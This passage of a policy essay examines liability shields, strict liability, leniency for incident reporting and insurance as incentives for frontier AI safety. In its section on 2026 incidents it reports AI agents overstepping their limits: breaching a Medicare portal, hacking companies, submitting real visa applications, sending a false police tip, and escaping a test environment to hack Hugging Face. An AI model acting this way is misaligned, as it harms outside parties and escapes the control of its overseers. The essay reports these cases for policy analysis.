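Much of that $70 million comes from the threat of liability rather than from immunity. Suppose the safety program cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the program alone saves the developer $63 million a year in expected damages, and immunity adds only $7 million. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, immunity would add nothing, because a careful developer would not have to pay anyway. Real courts make mistakes and trials are expensive, so the main benefit of immunity to a careful developer may be protection from court errors and legal costs.

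A weak standard makes immunity more valuable to the developer. If certification requires only cutting the chance to 0.8%, immunity spares the developer $56 million a year in expected damages, which the public bears instead.

Certification also reduces the reward for doing more than the standard requires. If an accident that would cause $7 billion in losses had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, an extra $2 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $3.5 million a year in expected harm. A developer liable for the harm would buy the safeguard, but an immune one would save nothing by doing so. If the accident happened, the victims would bear the losses.

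All these figures assume that the developer could pay $7 billion. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. If *h* is the yearly chance of an accident, *D* the damages and *W* the most the firm can lose, full immunity is worth

*h* × min(*D*, *W*)

A start-up with $500 million in assets and insurance would expect to pay $5 million a year in damages, one fourteenth of the expected harm. The largest developers can pay far more, but a catastrophe could bankrupt them too. Weil imagines an accident that kills a million people. At only $1 million per death, the damages would be $1 trillion, and a developer with $100 billion to lose would treat the accident as if it did a tenth of that harm. Protection from lawsuits is therefore a poor reward for preventing the worst accidents, because the developer never expected to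 pay most of the damages.

### Earlier safe harbors for security

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because companies feared that lawsuits could ruin them if their anti-terrorism products failed to stop an attack. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product or service and can cap the seller's liability at the amount of insurance it requires the seller to carry. A higher level of approval adds a presumption that the seller is not liable at all, which victims can overcome only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the application. The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security, so the reward does attract applicants.

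No one knows whether the SAFETY Act has made anyone safer. Its protection applies only after the secretary of homeland security declares an act of terrorism, and it seems never to have decided a case. MGM Resorts invoked the law after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, because its security contractor had been approved under it. The secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and MGM settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on its claim to protection. Attacks are also too rare to show whether approved products work better than others.

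Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act gives a business that suffers a data breach an affirmative defense against claims that its security was inadequate. To qualify, the business must have had a written security program that reasonably followed a recognized framework, such as those from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The defense covers tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful injury, but not claims for breach of contract. No agency certifies the business in advance, so it has to prove its compliance after the breach. Several other states have copied the idea, although nobody appears to have measured how many companies improved their security because of Ohio's law or whether breaches fell, and Ohio has no register of companies that rely on it.

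A 2021 amendment to the HITECH Act, a federal law on electronic health records, gives hospitals and insurers a weaker form of protection that does not block private lawsuits. When the health department sets a fine or decides how long to continue an audit, it must consider whether the organization had recognized security practices in place for the previous 12 months. The department does not appear to have published how often it reduced a penalty for this reason, so the size of the reward and its effect on security are unknown.

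These laws show that legislators can write a workable safe harbor, but not that safe harbors increase safety. Ohio and the health department were also able to borrow security frameworks that companies had used for years, whereas frontier AI has no equally settled standard.

### Dean Ball's plan and California's SB 813

The most developed proposal for AI comes from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House science office. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, which would write safety standards and compete for developers' business. A developer that chose one of these bodies and submitted to a yearly audit would receive immunity from tort claims when other people misuse its models. It would lose the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly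 negligent, and it would remain liable if a model escaped from the developer's testing environment and harmed someone.

Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks that without similar protection, a developer of general-purpose intelligence could face claims over almost anything people do with it. He also expects lawyers to pursue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target whatever its share of the blame. He also notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. That seems a better argument for a compensation fund than for immunity,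 and Ball's seven-point outline does not include such a fund.

Competing certifiers might lower their standards to attract customers. In Ball's plan, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But it could also make officials reluctant to revoke a license, since that might expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

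California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began as a similar plan. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifiers. Under the March 2025 version, certification was an affirmative defense against any claim except intentional misconduct. *SB 813 (McNerney)*, an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies using certified systems would have a reason not to look for dangers, because then nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

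McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken due care, but a victim could rebut this with evidence, and companies using the system would get no protection. Consumer lawyers had opposed the original bill, arguing that courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, also opposed it, partly because it used vague terms and kept industry out of the certifying bodies. Since these industry groups opposed the bill, the protection was probably not worth much to companies on the terms offered.

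The bill stalled in a committee on May 23, 2025, according to Plural Policy. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection. The version that became law on September 9, 2026 contains no liability shield. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must, by January 1, 2028, set criteria for approving independent verification organizations, but developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

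That gives developers little they did not already have, as the consumer lawyers' argument implies, although an audit by a state-approved organization might impress a jury more. The organizations are also allowed to take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this safeguard is too weak, because auditors still have a reason to please companies that might hire them again.

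### Senator Lummis's bill and the 2026 state bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a narrower federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It would make a developer immune from claims over errors that its AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, tests and limitations, as well as the instructions that shape its behavior. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, and could lose its immunity for harm that a late update caused. The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

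*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation* (Lummis's office, 2025) denied that this was "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. An injured patient could therefore still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance. The bill mainly rewards disclosure, which is easier to check than safety. It would do little about catastrophic misuse, which rarely involves a professional serving a client. PolicySoup's *S. 2081* still listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

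The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in the Illinois General Assembly as SB 3444, would have protected AI developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on its tests. The bill required no independent audit and set no minimum safety standard for the protocol.

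The Illinois bill would have given developers a large reward for very little additional work. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the bill would have accepted compliance with another state's similar rules. OpenAI supported the bill, and PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. The bill never left the state senate and went back to the Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The Daily Herald reported that Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which sets reporting standards for the largest developers.

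Ohio's HB 628 is closer to Ball's plan. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) explains that the bill would give both developers and companies using a verified system a presumption against liability, but only for the risks that the verifier was licensed to check. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had caused the injury through one of a few listed acts, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or hiding a newly discovered risk. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. The amended version of SB 813 also used the term "rebuttable presumption", but any persuasive contrary evidence could have defeated that presumption. The Ohio bill went to a House committee in February 2026, the last action that BillTrack50 lists.

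Virginia's more cautious 2026 law orders a state commission to study independent verification organizations. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the first state law to advance the idea. None of these bills has given a frontier developer a working safe harbor, so no one can yet observe how developers would respond to one.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that courts should increase developers' liability by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that a developer pays for harm its systems cause even if it followed every best practice. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so following best practices may not be enough. The right precaution may be to delay a release, and a developer protected from lawsuits once it completes a checklist has no reason to wait. Developers also know more about their own systems than a regulator does, and Weil wants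 liability to give them a financial reason to use that knowledge.

His proposal deals with bankruptcy by imposing punitive damages after near misses. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the larger risk too. This works only if there are enough near misses. Suppose a court can collect at most $10 billion from a developer. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could make developers pay for a harm of up to $10 trillion, but with only ten near misses, the limit would be $100 billion. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses unless the law rewarded them for reporting.

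In its 2024 comments on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic took a position between immunity and strict liability. It preferred deterrence over enforcement before harm occurs. It accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed to the catastrophe. Weil considers this "deeply inadequate" because best practices may fail and because a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody able to collect damages.

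Ball and Weil disagree mainly about how good a safety standard can be. A safe harbor does little damage if its standard already includes most of the precautions worth taking. That may be true of routine data security, but Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice in frontier AI auditing at the lowest of their four levels. So Weil has the stronger case for now on catastrophic risks. Ball's worry is more convincing for ordinary crimes, where a developer may be one of several companies involved and far from the most responsible.

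Weil accepts that even developers held liable for every accident would probably spend too little on safety research, and he suggests prizes and subsidies to fill the gap.

### The Trump administration's turn to liability

The Trump administration has rejected legal protection for developers. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is for "the creators" to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026) quoted him as saying that the companies "can slow down any time they want to."

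Bessent accused the companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a liability shield. But in Wright's account, the recent request was for an antitrust waiver. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety standards with one another. According to Pringle, Amodei also wanted government help to make safety standards legally binding, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said governments should put guardrails around the technology. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is a better example of what Bessent was criticizing.

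Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts doubtful. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or its customer pays when an AI agent causes harm. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, a standard that is hard to apply to software that acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that current law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. If Weil is right, the administration is relying on a threat of liability that does not yet exist for some of the harms it cares about.

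Several proposals in Congress would strengthen the threat of lawsuits. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers liable even if they took reasonable care. The act would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

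Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability could discourage open-source AI and push developers to compete with their own customers. Ball makes a similar point about models that anyone can download. He expects almost any liability rule to become strict liability for their developers, because they can never control these models as tightly as a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

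If Congress adopted strict liability, it would also have more to offer developers in a later bargain. Even a careful developer would then expect to pay some damages ($7 million a year in the earlier example) and might accept demanding audits in exchange for a cap on them. Under today's negligence rules, the same developer has much less to gain from such a deal.

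## Lighter penalties for firms that report incidents

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide them. A government can offset this by promising lower penalties to firms that report what went wrong. Reporting itself contributes to safety, because other developers can then fix the same weakness before it hurts anyone. The firm that reports gains little, because it already knows about the failure and telling others exposes it to fines, lawsuits and bad press.

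On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia. The plane hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

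### When reporting costs less than silence

Let *R* be everything a firm expects to lose if it reports an incident, *F* everything it would lose if someone else exposed the incident, and *k* the chance of that happening. A firm that cares only about money reports when

*R* ≤ *kF*

Suppose a firm has an incident that has a 20% chance of being discovered if the firm doesn't report it. Discovery would bring a $50 million fine and another $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so staying silent costs $12 million on average (0.2 × 60). Reporting makes the $10 million loss certain, so the firm will report only if the fine drops to $2 million or less, a cut of at least 96%. If the chance of discovery is 50%, silence costs $30 million on average and a 60% cut is enough. At 10%, silence costs only $6 million on average, so the firm stays quiet even if the government waives the whole fine.

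So leniency works best alongside good detection, and it need not weaken deterrence. If the fine for firms that report is $2 million, the incident costs the firm $12 million whether or not it reports, so the firm has as much reason as before to prevent the incident. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the general version of this argument in 1994.

Firms need a different reward for reporting near misses. When nobody was hurt and no law was broken, there is no fine to waive, and the main deterrent to reporting is embarrassment. If publicity would cost a firm $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, staying silent has an expected cost of $2 million. A promise of confidentiality that lowered the expected cost of reporting to $1 million would change the firm's decision.

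*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, which suggests that near misses are common.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which combines both rewards. It began in April 1976 and takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The FAA pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program.

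According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. To keep the reporter's identity confidential, NASA then removes all identifying details, returns the strip bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

That strip is valuable if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The agency can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if the person meets four conditions:

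- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 hazard alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to small, specific fixes. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA also says the reports considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity during critical phases of flight.

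This is good evidence that people will report under these terms and that officials use what they learn. It doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented, which NASA accepts can't be known. Handling the reports also takes money. In an older article by InvestigateWest, the system's director said that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

Copying the design does not guarantee the same response in another industry. NASA runs a similar program for American railroads, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. An important reason may be that the railroad program depended on companies agreeing to join, whereas a pilot can file a report to protect their own license.

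### The EPA's audit policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. Under a policy it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company must disclose the violation within 21 days of finding it and promptly correct it. The EPA can then waive the punitive part of the fine entirely if the company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, or cut it by 75% otherwise. The EPA can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, those that caused serious harm, and those that legally required monitoring would have revealed.

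Companies used the policy mostly for small problems. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared disclosed violations with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve reporting duties than emissions. The comparison of *R* and *kF* predicts this, since a company risks little by admitting to a missing form. The policy's exclusions probably also kept out some of the worst violations.

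Even minor disclosures can reveal something about a company. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted their attention to other facilities, so closer scrutiny does not explain the improvement. However, managers who had already decided to clean up would be more likely to disclose, so some of the improvement may be a selection effect, and leniency may do more to identify careful firms than to make firms careful.

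In a 2008 paper, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Companies seem to report themselves more readily when they think the regulator might catch them.

### AI incidents in 2026

AI developers had many incidents to report in 2026. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

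Anthropic's disclosures in October involved a different kind of delay. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip only in late September, and the police heard about it in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

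Lighter penalties could have shortened OpenAI's delay, because the company knew what had happened and chose to wait. They would have done much less to shorten Anthropic's delay in reporting the false tip, because Anthropic could not report something it had not noticed and needed better monitoring.

Developers also have reason to doubt that reporting incidents will benefit them. After OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI published a report, let outsiders investigate and notified the European Union's AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It may well have been right, but other developers will notice that OpenAI was investigated after coming forward.

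### The White House demand and the later offer

The Trump administration first tried to threaten AI developers into reporting incidents. In early October its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials overseeing advanced AI, told developers to report rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately. The group's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The administration described reporting as an obligation, but its statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

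*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news article by the software vendor Emergent that cites an unnamed official, says that in mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The limit would last 12 months and could be extended. Officials reportedly thought that existing enforcement standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

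A threat and an offer can work together, because the threat raises *F* and the offer lowers *R*. But this offer may be worth little, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, so developers already faced few federal penalties. Federal advice also can't stop private lawsuits, state enforcement or foreign investigations. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company knew and when.

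The 12-month limit is also a problem because reports are permanent. A developer deciding whether to file one in the eleventh month needs to know whether an agency could use it in the thirteenth. The offer would be more valuable if it permanently protected any report filed during the 12 months.

Who receives the reports also matters. The task force put Emil Michael, the defense under secretary, in charge of designing the reporting system. Michael had argued earlier in the year that Anthropic was a risk to military operations, and his department buys AI from several of the companies that would report to it. The FAA had NASA collect its reports to avoid this kind of conflict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is a closer equivalent to NASA than the defense department is, since it sets technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. In October, it and two security agencies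 published voluntary guidance that created channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

### What the protection should leave out

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure, with follow-up to check that they fixed it. The EPA's policy already makes correction a condition of leniency, and an AI program could do the same.

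Several of the aviation and environmental exclusions would also suit AI:

- **Deliberate violations.** A developer that knowingly switches off a safeguard to release a model sooner should not escape the penalty by reporting the breach that follows.
- **Savings from the violation.** If skipping a safeguard saves $10 million, a full waiver would let the developer skip it, confess and keep the money.
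- **Late reports.** The FAA's 10 days can start when a person *should* have known of the violation. A similar rule would give developers a reason to monitor their agents, because a company that failed to look for two months could lose its protection.

The FAA's requirement of five years without a violation would be too strict for AI, because a developer that runs thousands of agents could lose protection almost immediately. A more reasonable rule would deny protection for repeats of a failure that the developer had promised to fix.

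Protection should also apply only to penalties. Injured people should still be able to sue, for the same reasons that broad legal immunity is risky. Protection should cover only the incident in the report. Otherwise a developer could report many trivial incidents, as the EPA's experience suggests it would, and gain goodwill that protects it when a serious one is discovered.

### Whether leniency can replace a duty to report

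Evidence from other industries suggests that voluntary reporting can't replace mandatory reporting, at least for serious harm. Airlines must report certain accidents whether or not their pilots use the voluntary system. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in a central Food and Drug Administration database come from medical device manufacturers that are legally required to report. They also cite a study that found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

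A duty to report only works if its definition covers the incidents that matter. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. AI reporting laws have a similar gap. California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

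GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near-miss reporting is voluntary in most industries, but requiring it would make leniency more useful. Hiding a near miss would become a violation, so the government would have a penalty to reduce for firms that come forward. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, proposes a way to create such a penalty without a new offense. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined a reporting program and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. With a $50 million deposit and a 20% chance of discovery, hiding an incident would cost a developer an extra $10 million on average.

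Wei and Heim doubt that one system can be used both to punish firms and to learn from their reports, because fear of punishment discourages reporting. They suggest that governments may need two separate systems. AI developers could have to report serious incidents to a regulator, while their engineers could report near misses confidentially to an agency that cannot punish anyone. Confidentiality would be harder to keep than in aviation, where an unnamed pilot is one of many thousands. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed report could identify the company even without its name.

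## Insurance premiums that depend on safety

Incident reports would also help insurers tell careful developers from careless ones and charge them different premiums. A lower premium is a selective incentive that need not cost taxpayers anything, since an insurer that judges the risk correctly recovers the discount through smaller claims. Insurers lose their own money if they misjudge the risk, so they have a better reason to look closely than an auditor the developer pays.

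### How safer conduct lowers a premium

A developer buys liability insurance because a court might order it to pay damages. The insurer estimates that risk and sets a premium. If the developer shows that it has become safer, the insurer can charge less. The insurer may also inspect the developer or attach conditions to the policy so that the developer stays safe. Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out to a California working group on frontier AI that little of this happens without liability. Under today's negligence rules, a developer that follows common practice may owe its victims very little.

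Suppose the law held developers strictly liable. In the earlier example, the $100 million safety program cuts the yearly chance of a $7 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%. An insurer that covers the first $2 billion of damage would expect claims of $20 million a year without the program and $2 million with it. It could therefore cut the premium by $18 million, about a quarter of the $70 million incentive gap.

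Real premiums for catastrophe cover can be far higher than expected claims, because the insurer is unsure of the risk and must hold capital in reserve. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates from conversations with insurers that cover for AI catastrophes would cost about 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. Technology companies typically pay 0.3% to 3% for "errors and omissions" policies, which cover ordinary product failures. The table shows how large a discount would have to be at those prices.

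| Policy limit and type | Yearly premium | Discount that closes a $70 million gap |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, errors and omissions | $0.3–3 million | Impossible, even if the policy is free |
| $500 million, catastrophe | $30–50 million | Impossible, even if the policy is free |
| $2 billion, catastrophe | $120–200 million | 35% to 58% |
| $20 billion, catastrophe | $1.2–2 billion | 3.5% to 6% |

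The last two rows are hypothetical, because Trout expects insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million unless the government intervenes.

Car insurers often give a 20% discount for Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, according to a Cato Institute article. The same discount on the premium for $2 billion of AI cover would save the developer $24 million to $40 million. The discount could be larger if a good audit makes the insurer less uncertain about the risk, since much of the premium covers that uncertainty.

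### When insurance makes a developer less careful

Insurance can also create moral hazard, where the insured take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. The next table shows how much the safety program saves two developers each year in expected damages and premiums: one that could pay the full $7 billion, and a start-up with $500 million. Premiums here equal expected claims, and the "flat" premium is the same whether or not the developer runs the program.

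| Developer | No insurance | $2 billion of cover, flat premium | $2 billion of cover, premium matches risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $7 billion | $63 million | $45 million | $63 million |
| Can pay $500 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $22.5 million |

A flat premium reduces the large developer's financial incentive to be careful by $18 million. Accurate pricing only restores the incentive that liability alone would have provided. For the start-up, accurate pricing makes safety work five times as valuable, because the premium reflects damage that the company could never have paid for on its own. But the start-up would buy this much cover only if the law required it, because the $20 million premium exceeds its own expected loss of $5 million.

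Accurate pricing is a strong assumption. If careful developers pass the insurer's inspection 90% of the time and careless ones pass 40% of the time, the discount gives developers only half as much incentive to be careful as it would with accurate pricing. The program then saves the large developer $54 million, less than it would save with no insurance.

### Workers' compensation and car insurance

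The best evidence on whether premiums change behavior comes from workers' compensation, which pays employees injured on the job regardless of fault. Insurers set many of its premiums by experience rating, so an employer with more past claims pays more.

*Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a national household survey with federal data on deaths at work. It estimated that without workers' compensation, fatality rates would rise by more than 20%, so the incentive from higher premiums seems to outweigh any moral hazard. The effect is large, but the estimate extrapolates to a world without the program and covers the whole insurance system rather than experience rating alone.

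A California study, *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), better isolates the premium's effect. The state's rating bureau gives each eligible employer a score that compares its claims with those of similar employers. A score above 100% generally raises the premium, and one below lowers it. The study tracked employers before and after their first score and compared them with unrated employers of similar size in the same industry. In the first year, claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% more at the newly rated employers.

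The bureau's researchers also followed employers whose scores rose from below 100% to above it. These employers have usually just had a particularly bad year, so their claims would probably fall anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers started the comparison from a later year that did not affect the score. By the third year after the increase, claims had fallen 8% more than at other rated employers, and 15% more in construction. The researchers did not test whether employers became less careful about safety when their scores improved.

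Other studies mostly agree. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found "moderate evidence" that both introducing experience rating and strengthening it are associated with fewer injuries. However, *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems* (Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues, 2012) objected that many studies draw firm conclusions from indirect measures and pay little attention to how employers respond.

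Under experience rating, an employer can lower its premium by preventing injuries or by preventing claims. Ontario strengthened experience rating for all firms in 2004, and *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) examined 21,558 firms there from 1998 to 2007. Several kinds of claims became less common, but they were already falling, and the uneven pattern suggested that firms may have been managing claims and costs. Emile Tompa told Canadian HR Reporter that experience rating seemed to affect what employers did after an injury more than whether they prevented one. Injured Workers Online, an advocacy site, says experience rating rewards employers for suppressing claims and for sending temporary agency workers to do the most dangerous jobs.

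Results from car insurance are similarly mixed. Under the French bonus-malus system, a driver's premium falls by 5% after a year without an at-fault accident and rises by 25% after each such accident. The rise is proportional, so each accident makes the next one more expensive. In a 2003 paper, the economists Jaap Abbring, Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean Pinquet found no evidence that this made French drivers more careful. In Quebec, however, the public insurer began basing premiums on drivers' penalty points in 1992, and Georges Dionne and colleagues estimated that traffic violations fell by about 15%. Violations are far more common than accidents, so an insurer can learn more about how someone drives from penalty points.

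A few years without a catastrophe reveal little about how safe an AI developer is, so an insurer would also have to base premiums on more frequent events, such as security failures or near misses. The developer would then have a reason to hide those events, just as some employers appear to discourage claims.

### What cyber insurers learned

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest existing market to AI insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how poorly it rewarded security. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Insurers usually judged a company's security by a long questionnaire, which missed technical details such as how the company had set up its encryption. As a result, most premiums depended on revenue and industry, and companies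 that improved their security often got little or no discount.

More thorough inspections might have helped, but insurers feared that customers would leave for less demanding rivals. Some insurers also sent lawyers to manage the response to an attack, and those lawyers sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been missing. This protected the customer in court but deprived the insurer of information it needed to recommend better security. Insurance can also increase the danger to other companies. *The Dark Side of Insurance* notes that ransoms paid by insurers help hackers finance further attacks.

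Trout gives a more favorable account. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected that year. Losses surged in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes mainly to the pandemic, and later returned to normal. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he adds that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some of the controls they require. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. Tech Policy Press also links its spread to insurers' worries about cyber risk.

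Healthy profits show that insurers charged enough on average, but not that customers became more secure, because an insurer can make money by basing premiums on revenue and excluding the worst losses. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how many attacks the required controls prevented. Still, insurers seem to have had more success refusing to cover companies without a basic safeguard than adjusting premiums to each company's security.

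### Whether insurers make good regulators

Two groups of legal scholars interpret this history very differently. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an agency doesn't. It also gathers data from thousands of customers who each know little about their own risks. And it can charge less to companies that take a precaution instead of requiring it, so that companies adopt the precaution where it is cheap or especially useful.

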